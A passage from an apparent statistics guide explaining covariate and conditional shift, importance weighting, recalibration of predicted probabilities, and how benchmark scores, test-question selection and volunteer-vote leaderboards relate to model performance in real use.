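The data from the 10,000 volunteers underestimate the speech recogniser's failure rate, but they may still be good enough to train a model. The developer might want to predict from a user's age how likely a request is to fail, so that the service can offer some people a keyboard instead. The recogniser fails for 20% of volunteers over 60 and 5% of younger ones, and both figures are right for the service's users without any weighting. The volunteers' average is too low only because 5% of them are over 60, compared with 30% of all users, and a prediction for one person does not depend on the age mix.

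A skewed dataset can be enough for prediction if people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk in the dataset as in deployment, and if the dataset includes enough of every kind of person the model will be used on. The model must also be flexible enough to fit all of them at once. Otherwise, reducing its errors on some people increases its errors on others, and the mix of people in the dataset affects that balance.

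### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Covariate shift and conditional shift, which can make experimental results differ between sites, can also make a model fail. Let $p$ describe the data a model learns from and $q$ the cases it meets in deployment. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs differs:

$$q(x) \neq p(x), \qquad q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x).$$

Under conditional shift, $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ for some inputs. Both usually happen together.

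If the dataset comes from the deployment population, having no conditional shift is the same as having ignorable selection. But conditional shift can also arise without any selection, for example when a bank uses a model trained on one country's data in another country, or keeps using a model after a recession starts.

The kind of shift a developer faces also depends on what the dataset records. If the recogniser fails for 12% of older volunteers but 20% of older users, the difference is conditional shift for a model that uses only a person's age. If the difference arises because the volunteers speak more clearly, it becomes covariate shift once the developer adds a measure of clarity to the model.

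### Importance weighting

A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the outcome is $y$. Squared error is one example. Training usually looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss on the training data, while the developer wants a low average loss in deployment. Under covariate shift, the deployment loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \iint \ell(f(x), y)\, p(y \mid x)\, q(x)\, dy\, dx = \iint \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, \ell(f(x), y)\, p(y \mid x)\, p(x)\, dy\, dx.$$

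The first step replaces $q(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$, since the two are equal under covariate shift. The second multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which must be positive wherever $q(x)$ is. The last expression is the average training loss with each example weighted by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Minimising this weighted loss is called importance weighting. For the volunteers, the weight is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for an older person and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for a younger one. These are in the same ratio as the post-stratification weights of 600 and 73.7.

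The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that importance weighting is needed when a model is misspecified, but not otherwise. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result.

A straight line fitted to the curve $y = x^2$ is a simple example of a misspecified model. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance and the variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the line is $x - 1/6$. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the covariance is 1/4 and the variance is still 1/12, so the slope is 3 and the line is $3x - 13/6$.

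Suppose that 90% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, but every input in deployment lies between 1 and 2. The importance weights are 0 in the first range and 10 in the second. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in each range.

| Model | Fit | Typical error, 0 to 1 | Typical error, 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, inputs from 0 to 1 only | $x - 1/6$ | 0.07 | 1.16 |
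| Line, mixed inputs, no weights | $1.62x - 0.44$ | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Line, mixed inputs, weighted | $3x - 13/6$ | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Quadratic, with or without weights | $x^2$ | 0 | 0 |

Weighting works here because some of the training data lie in the second range. If they all lay between 0 and 1, no weighting could produce a slope above 2, let alone 3.

The quadratic model needs no weights because it can fit both ranges at once. If the outcomes were noisy, weights could make it worse by discarding 900 of the 1,000 training examples, which would otherwise help locate the curve. The quadratic would also find the curve from inputs between 0 and 1 alone, but only because its formula happens to be right. A model that copies the outcome of the nearest training example is far more flexible, yet without data above 1 it would predict about 1 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4.

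Gogolashvili and colleagues extended the result to kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the training data grow, the unweighted model approaches the best available fit for the training inputs, and the weighted model approaches the best available fit for deployment. The two fits are the same if the method can represent the true relationship. Even a flexible method can fail to do this, for instance when it produces only smooth curves and the true relationship has a sudden jump. They also proved that capping very large weights at a well-chosen level can make the method learn faster as data are added.

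### Why weights fade in deep networks

Deep neural networks can often fit every training example perfectly, which may leave no errors for weights to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested what effect weights have on such networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each, and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weightings. By then, changing the weights altered the labels given to individual test images about as little as changing the network's random starting point did. A language model learning to recognise paraphrases showed the same pattern.

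The explanation is simplest for a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. If such a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gradually moves the boundary to where the gap between the classes is widest. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it, which doesn't change where the gap is widest.

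Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function. Let $z$ be an example's margin, a score that is positive when the classifier gets the example right and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. For large margins, cross-entropy is about $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from the margin. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed amount eventually stops mattering. If the loss falls like $1/z$ instead, the weighted loss is $w/z$, so a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which still matters when margins are large.

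On two image datasets, a loss of this second kind beat cross-entropy with weights by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy. The best weights differed from the usual ones, however. In the case Wang and colleagues analysed mathematically, if one class had ten times as many training examples as the other, the rarer class needed a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

Byrd and Lipton used networks that are small by current standards, and they weighted the classes to be predicted, not the kinds of input. Their result also depends on training until the network fits every example, since stopping early preserved the effect of the weights. A penalty on large parameters restored some of that effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. A developer who weights a deep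 network should therefore check that the weights have changed its predictions.

### Which shift causes models to fail

Importance weighting cannot correct conditional shift, so it helps to know which kind of shift caused a model's errors. A fall in accuracy alone is not enough to tell. The tutorial *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic had developed it using data on 400,000 patients from three health systems. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of sepsis patients. The new patients may have differed from the original ones in characteristics that were recorded or in ones that were not.

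Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide up a fall in performance. An analyst can compare a model's errors for a given input only if that input occurs in both places. The method therefore uses a shared mix of inputs $s$, with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which favours inputs that are common in both. Write $R_p(x)$ and $R_q(x)$ for the model's average loss at input $x$ in each place. The increase in loss is then

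$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_p] - \mathbb{E}_p[R_p]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_q - R_p]}_{\text{conditional shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_q] - \mathbb{E}_s[R_q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

The split depends on the choice of shared mix. Suppose again that the recogniser fails for 12% of older volunteers and 20% of older users, and that the overall failure rate rises from 5.35% among the original volunteers to 9.5% in deployment. Older people make up 9.6% of the shared mix, so conditional shift accounts for 0.096 × 8 = 0.8 points, or 19% of the increase. Under the formula for effects at different sites, described earlier, which uses the deployment mix instead, conditional shift would account for 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, or 58%.

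Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to WhyShift, a collection of five datasets of census records, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They trained models on one place, period or age group and tested them on another, for 169 pairs. They report in the introduction that conditional shift was the main cause of the fall in accuracy in 80% of pairs, but later that it caused more than half of the fall in 87% of pairs. The table shows one pair from each of the study's seven settings.

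| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy | Due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
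| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers created the last pair artificially to produce covariate shift. The 169 pairs are weaker evidence than 169 independent pairs would be, because all the pairs in a setting share the same training data. Liu and colleagues also say every pair lost more than 8 points, which is not true of the comparison between 2010 and 2017. That comparison showed mostly covariate shift, so the main finding may apply better to models used in a new place than to models that remain in use in the same place.

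An expanded version of the study, released in August 2025, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Liu and colleagues again found that conditional shift was the most common kind, and also that methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. Many of these methods use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. This protects a model only if the real change resembles the worst case the developer allowed for.

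Adding a missing variable helped much more in one case. When Liu and colleagues gave the California income model a census variable on how well people speak English, its accuracy fell by 2.1 points in Puerto Rico instead of 10.3. Without that variable, the model could not account for much of the difference in English ability between California and Puerto Rico.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) came to a different tentative conclusion in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. TableShift contains 15 prediction tasks from areas such as health, education and finance. Each tests a model on a group absent from its training data, such as pupils at other schools or patients with another type of insurance. Accuracy fell by about 1 point when predicting income in a new region and by 34 points when predicting pupils' answers at new schools. It generally fell more where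 the overall frequency of the outcome differed more between the training and test groups. An exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift might explain most of the remaining differences.

Neither result can separate the two kinds of shift. The frequency of an outcome can change because the mix of people changes or because the risk for each kind of person changes. The exploratory analysis found that a model's predictions changed more where its inputs had changed more. But a trained model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so conditional shift could not have affected them. The finding is therefore weak evidence against WhyShift, and Gardner and colleagues say it needs further analysis.

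The two studies agree about robust methods. None of the 19 methods in TableShift consistently beat standard boosted trees. Methods designed to handle distribution shift sometimes narrowed the accuracy gap between groups in the training data and new groups, but they did so by becoming less accurate on the groups in the training data.

### Why images may differ from tables

Conditional shift is common in tables because a table usually leaves out something that affects the outcome. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of one-bedroom flats, which rented for an average of $3,075 a month in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model that uses a flat's size and age but not its location will face conditional shift if it is trained in one place and used in the other. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,650 pairs of US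 states across three census tasks and also found conditional shift more common than covariate shift.

In most image tasks, a person chooses the label by looking at the image. A photograph of a cat shows a cat wherever it was taken, so an image's label should stay the same unless the labelling is careless. The main danger is therefore that the training data lack some kinds of image, and broader data can help. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On five sets of unusual images, CLIP was 6 to 74 percentage points more accurate than a model trained on ImageNet's roughly one million pictures.

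This argument depends on where the label comes from. If a radiologist labels a chest X-ray by reading it, the image contains nearly everything that determines the label. If the label records whether the patient develops cancer within five years, it also depends on smoking, age and treatment, which the image shows only partly. The second task therefore has the same weakness as prediction from tabular data.

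The speech recogniser turns sound into words, and the same sound usually corresponds to the same words no matter who volunteers. A shortage of older voices is therefore mainly covariate shift, and the developer can respond by collecting more of them. Predicting the recogniser's failures from a speaker's age is much more vulnerable to conditional shift, because age leaves out most of what makes a voice hard to understand.

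If nobody can identify the missing variable, a few labelled examples from the new population can help. Zeng and colleagues turned each census record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled records from the new state. For public health insurance, this further training improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs of training state and new state. The method used another 32 labelled records to choose its settings, so it used 64 in total.

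### Survey weights in health models

Researchers often train health models on government surveys whose weights are known. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine steps for using such data, from preparing them to deploying the model. Its example is the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which oversamples older adults. People aged 60 to 79 made up 40% of its 2021–2023 sample but only 27% of the population. The diabetes rate was therefore 14.9% in the sample but 12.1% after weighting to represent the population.

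Survey weights changed the measured performance of a simple model that predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. Oh and colleagues found that the model scored a random person with diabetes above a random person without it 74.3% of the time in the raw sample and 77.5% of the time with survey weights. The population has a larger share of young adults without diabetes than the raw sample, and a model that uses age can easily rank them low, which may explain the difference.

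The evidence that weights improved training was mixed. In one experiment with boosted trees, weighted training raised the weighted score from 80.9% to 83.0%, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Under cross-validation, which tests each model on data left out of its training, weighted training lowered the score from 76.8% to 76.3%. All the scores were higher in the first experiment, possibly because the researchers tested the models on the data used to train them, so the cross-validated result is probably the better guide.

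This pattern fits the theory of importance weighting. A score for the population is an average over people, so it depends on having the right mix of people. Weights that mostly correct for age may do little to improve a flexible model that already uses age. Oh and colleagues recommend weighting the evaluation if researchers can make only one change.

The guideline also covers how to split the data. The survey selects areas first and then people within them, and people from the same area tend to resemble one another. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can score well by learning local peculiarities. The guideline therefore keeps everyone from an area in the same set. In the diabetes example this lowered the scores slightly, but only 6 of the 15 planned splits were usable.

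All of this relies on weights from a survey with a known design. Oh and colleagues list nonprobability samples, such as electronic health records, among the open problems.

### Recalibrating predicted probabilities

If a model is calibrated, 20% of the requests to which it assigns a 20% risk will fail. Calibration in the training data may not carry over to users, even without conditional shift. A model that assigns every request a risk of 5.75% is calibrated for the 10,000 volunteers, but 9.5% of users' requests fail. A model that assigns 20% to older people and 5% to younger ones stays calibrated when the age mix changes.

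A developer may know how common an outcome is in the new population without having any individual outcomes from it. There is a simple correction under label shift, which means that the outcome's frequency changes but people with a given outcome have the same characteristics as before. If $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ are the old and new frequencies, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q(y=1 \mid x)}{q(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{p(y=1 \mid x)}{p(y=0 \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_q/(1-\pi_q)}{\pi_p/(1-\pi_p)}.$$

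Adjusting for a diabetes frequency of 14.9% in the sample and 12.1% in the population multiplies the odds by 0.79, which lowers a predicted risk of 30% to 25%. This adjustment would be a mistake for the health survey if its sample differs from the population only in age and the model already uses age. Diabetes would then be less common in the population because fewer people are old, but the risk at a given age would be the same, so the prediction should stay at 30%. The developer cannot tell from the overall frequency whether the adjustment is appropriate.

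Adjusting a model to match the overall frequency can also leave individual predictions wrong. Suppose a model learned from the volunteers that the recogniser fails for 12% of older people and 5% of younger ones, but the true figures among users are 20% and 5%. Multiplying all the odds by 1.38 brings the average prediction to the correct 9.5%, but the prediction for older users rises only to 15.8%, which is too low, and the prediction for younger users rises to 6.8%, which is too high. Correcting both requires outcomes from each age group in the deployment population.

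Oh and colleagues found little research on this stage and conclude that there is no established procedure for it. Only two of the 16 papers they reviewed adjusted a model for the population in which it would be used. Recalibrating on another nonprobability sample can make a good model worse. If the prostate-cancer model tested on UK Biobank was accurate for the general population, recalibrating it on those volunteers would have made its predictions too high for everyone else.

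## Test scores as estimates of performance in use

Developers often report a model's score on a benchmark, a public set of test items with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Most benchmarks rank models by score on a leaderboard. Benchmark items are a nonprobability sample of the tasks people bring to a model. Benchmark builders write the items, copy them from exams or scrape them from the web, and then discard some, so nobody knows how likely any given task was to be included. A company choosing a model may still take its score as a sign of how often the model will be right for the company's own users.

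Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to psychological tests. A psychologist who infers intelligence from scores on a set of puzzles has to justify that inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers do the same for benchmarks by stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, looking for evidence on each, and narrowing the conclusion where the evidence is weak.

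### Three conclusions from one score

Suppose a language model answers 70% of 200 science questions correctly. That 70% could describe its performance on those 200 questions, on similar questions that the same people might have written, or on the questions that users will ask. The conditions in this table for similar questions, and most of those for users' questions, come from Freiesleben and Zezulka.

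| The model is right on about 70% of | Conditions |
|---|---|
| These 200 questions | The marking is correct, and there are enough runs to average out luck |
| Similar questions | The model is independent of the test questions; the questions are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Users' questions | All of the above; the score holds up on related datasets and under other marking rules; the questions capture the task and its variety; the marking reflects what users count as success; each kind of question is as common in the test as in use |

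The last condition is an addition to theirs. Their analysis of ImageNet covers only performance on the abstract task of image classification. That task, like the set of all photographs a camera could take, has no average error rate until somebody specifies how common each kind of case is.

The way answers are marked can also make a test score differ from performance in use. In the ImageNet competition, an answer counted as correct if any of a model's five guesses matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could get full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". An app that shows users only one label would need a different measure.

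### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the first two of these conclusions in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

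The two need different margins of error. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so let $p_i$ be its chance of getting question $i$ right. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the squared standard error of the average score is

$$\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nK} \quad \text{for benchmark accuracy}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nK} \quad \text{for generalised accuracy}.$$

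The bar denotes an average over questions. The extra term, $\mathrm{Var}(p)/n$, allows for the possibility that other questions would have been easier or harder.

Suppose the model always answers 120 of the 200 questions correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Its average score is 70%, $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is 0.05 and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is 0.16.

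| Runs of each question | 95% margin for benchmark accuracy | 95% margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 5.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 points |

More runs eventually remove all uncertainty about accuracy on the 200 questions, but they reveal little about accuracy on questions outside the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, warns that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, though it is valid for generalised accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

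Keller and colleagues also estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a relative of the multilevel regression that worked well on the Xbox panel. In its simplest form, such a model gives the chance $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

Here $a_m$ is the language model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The analyst fits one mixed model to the results for all the language models and questions, then averages each language model's predicted accuracy over the bell curve of question difficulty. Keller and colleagues tested this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. When the mixed model described the data well, its estimates were close to the simple averages and its intervals were narrower. The mixed model needs more assumptions than a simple average,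 although analysts can check some of them.

The mixed model can also show why a score is uncertain. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. According to NIST, the models were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore write more questions for the table test, but might do better to repeat the existing questions for the logic test.

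### Treating questions as random draws

Each interval for generalised accuracy treats the questions as random draws from a larger pool. The mixed model makes this assumption by giving $b_i$ a normal distribution, but nobody drew the questions at random. The pool is the set of questions the same people might have produced by the same methods, and the interval applies only to that pool.

Suppose half of the 200 questions are about chemistry, where the model is right 60% of the time, and half are about physics, where it is right 80% of the time. The score is 70%, with an interval of about 64% to 76%. If only 10% of users' science questions are about chemistry and the rest are about physics, accuracy in use is 78%. A benchmark of 20,000 questions in the same mix would only narrow the interval around 70%. Post-stratifying by subject would correct the score if the benchmark's physics questions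 were as hard for the model as the ones users ask. That is doubtful, since exam questions usually contain all the necessary information and have one agreed answer.

The margin of error also depends on which parts of the test the analyst treats as random. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares 210 pairs of speech recognisers on 50 languages. When only the speakers within each language were resampled, 201 pairs kept their order in at least 97.5% of draws. Resampling the languages too reduced this to 183 pairs. One recogniser stayed ahead of a version of OpenAI's Whisper in only 91% of these draws, so a test on another 50 languages could well reverse their order. Resampling still reuses the languages in the test, so it provides no evidence about languages that could never have entered it because they have no transcribed recordings.

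A similar problem affects tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, with a separate term for how well each model suits each benchmark. These benchmark-specific effects can change the ranking even if the models' average abilities stay the same. Adding tasks to the same nine benchmarks does not average these effects out. If they typically shift a model's score by 6 percentage points, the standard error of its average over the nine benchmarks is at least $6/\sqrt{9} = 2$ points. Even this calculation assumes the nine benchmarks are random draws from all the benchmarks that matter.

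### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet provided an early test of how well scores hold up on a new sample of similar items. The best error rate in its annual competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. But developers had used the same images for years, so they might have adapted their models to those images' quirks. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, models scored 11% to 14% lower on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same.

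The drop was smaller for newer models, whose developers had had more time to adapt to the old images. If such adaptation had caused the drop, it should have been at least as large for these models. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of images.

In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the difference to how the replication selected its images. Recht's team had shown each image to several paid workers, recorded the share who agreed that it matched its label, and chosen new images with shares similar to those of the originals. With so few workers per image, each share was a noisy measure of how clear the image was, so the new images could still differ in clarity from the originals even when their shares matched.

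As a simplified example, suppose 90% of workers would accept a clear image and 60% an ambiguous one. Clear images make up 80% of the original collection but only 40% of the new candidates. The team shows each image to ten workers and compares images that exactly eight of them accepted.

| | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images before selection | 80% | 40% |
| Workers who accepted each selected image | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
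| Clear images after selection | 87% | 52% |
| Accuracy of a model that is right on 85% of clear images and 55% of ambiguous ones | 81% | 70% |

The selected images match exactly on the recorded share, but accuracy differs by about 10 percentage points. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. An analyst who weights volunteers by a noisy measure of attitude or health faces the same problem.

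Neither set of images measures how accurate a model is in use. The original team collected photographs from search engines and discarded those whose labels workers disagreed on, which probably removed many difficult ones. About 20% of the remaining images have more than one plausible label. The usual margin of error for a test set of ImageNet's size is well under half a percentage point, but two careful attempts to follow the same procedure gave results more than 10 points apart. The gap could be larger for a population of photographs that neither team tried to match.

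### Questions chosen because models failed them

Some benchmark designers select questions based on the outcome the benchmark measures. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) says this is why scores were low when the test came out in early 2025.

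Selection of this kind can raise a later score even if the model has not changed. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 draft questions correctly. It fails about 500, and those become the test. When it takes the test, it gets about 250 right, so its score rises from 0% to 50% by chance. This rise happens only once, so it cannot explain continued improvement by later models.

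In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar filter to easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure looked absurd for such a capable model. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. Finally, they removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve and questions with unclear wording or wrong reference answers, which left 136 families of four related questions.

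The best of the 18 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt. When it had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, it succeeded 92.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Single-attempt accuracy better reflects the experience of someone who asks one question, while the stricter measure matters more for automated work in which any error spoils the result.

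Neither figure estimates how often users will see an error. Questions that the older models always answered correctly had no chance of inclusion, and nobody knows the inclusion probabilities of the others. Kelly and colleagues say that the test isn't a uniform sample of everyday queries. The error rate in everyday use could even be higher than the test's, because although removing questions that are easy for models makes the test harder, removing questions that are difficult for people makes it easier.

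In a simplified example, an older model fails 200 of 10,000 everyday questions, and those 200 become the test. The table shows two possible outcomes for a new model.

| Questions the new model fails | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 200 in the test | 40 | 40 |
| Among the other 9,800 | 60 | 460 |
| Error rate on the test | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate in use | 1% | 5% |

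The error rate in use is 2% of the test's error rate plus 98% of the error rate on everything else, and the test provides no information about the larger part.

Of the 18 models, 16 were released after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting questions, so the filter did not use those models' own mistakes. It could still affect their scores, because different models tend to fail the same questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. *HumanVQA* (2026) found less overlap among questions about images selected by how well people, rather than models, answered them. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly, only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of the eleven strong models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that selecting questions that models fail can make shared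 failures look more common than they are.

Even with the filter, the test is useful for finding weaknesses, which was Kelly and colleagues' aim. They found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Searching for failures over-represents them, which makes it an efficient way to find out what needs fixing but a poor way to estimate how often failures happen.

### Whether rankings carry over

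A developer who only needs to choose the better of two models may not need accurate error rates. Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than accuracies, because rankings usually stay the same when the dataset changes. If a test understates every model's error rate by a similar amount, the bias cancels when the developer compares the models, just as a constant bias cancels in a comparison of vaccination rates.

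Three hypothetical speech recognisers show when this works. Each has the same failure rate for volunteers as for users of the same age.

| Recogniser | Failures, over 60 | Failures, 60 or under | Volunteers (5% over 60) | Users (30% over 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 5.75% | 9.5% |
| B | 16% | 4% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| C | 14% | 6% | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Model B beats model A in both age groups, so it will beat A whatever the age mix. Model C is better than A for older people but worse for younger ones, and A scores higher on the volunteers even though C would serve the users better. A ranking of two models holds for any mix if one model is better on every kind of item. Otherwise, it depends on how common each kind is.

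The evidence from image classification mostly supports Hardt. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. The main model designs of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their relative improvements were similar. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite another study in which 16 models kept nearly the same order on other image collections. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about accuracy.

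However, Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design from scratch on the new data, so their result shows that designs that were good for one dataset were also good for another. A company that buys a finished model does not retrain it, so it needs the ranking of the trained models to hold on new data, which this result does not show.

Rankings of language models are less stable. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The Kendall correlation between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Even benchmarks on similar subjects often ranked models differently; the correlation between two sets of mathematics problems was only 0.55.

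Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had had more practice at particular kinds of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had argued that such practice could explain why one family of models seemed better than another. To remove this advantage, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same additional training for a benchmark before testing it. The average correlation between benchmarks rose to 0.76, which means that about 88% of pairs of models were in the same order on both benchmarks. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement between the two sets of mathematics problems, using a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data.

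Equal preparation may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest with no Nash equilibrium, so at least one developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If the organisers tune every model before testing, then under mild conditions the contest has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

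These results help a company that plans to train a model further for its own task. They are less helpful to one that will use a model as it comes, because the model's prior practice affects how well it serves users. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging models that are ready for use. Their study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and used mostly multiple-choice tests.

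Hardt does not extend the claim of stable rankings to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models to some popular ones can change the order of the strongest models. Changing the wording of a test can also change rankings. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests models that convert text into numbers for uses such as search. When the researchers rewrote, lengthened or translated the test texts, the new rankings had an average Kendall correlation with the originals of 0.555 in English and 0.761 on multilingual data. Rankings from repeats of the same kind of change agreed more closely with each other, so chance was not the main cause.

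Models are more likely to keep their order when the differences between them are large. In the comparison of speech recognisers on 50 languages, the order became uncertain only between recognisers at most four places apart, and the best recogniser stayed first in 99% of draws. A company can therefore be more confident using a benchmark to rule out weak models than to choose between the top two.

### Leaderboards built from volunteers' votes

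Some leaderboards rank models by preference instead of correct answers. On Arena, the best-known one, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Such leaderboards usually convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and sets

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a - \beta_b)}}.$$

A strength difference of 0.4, for instance, means that $a$ wins about 60% of the votes. The prompts come from real people, which is an advantage over exam questions. But visitors decide whether to come, what to type and how often to vote, so the votes are volunteer data. They also measure which reply visitors prefer, and a reply can win even when both are wrong.

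Giving each model a single strength score assumes that its advantage is the same for every kind of prompt. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) tested this by dividing votes by language and task and fitting a separate ranking to each group. Predicted win rates were close to 0% or 100% much more often in these groups than in groups formed at random or by the hour of the vote. The random groups account for the extreme results that smaller groups can produce by chance. Much of the apparent disagreement between voters therefore seems to arise from their using the models for different things.

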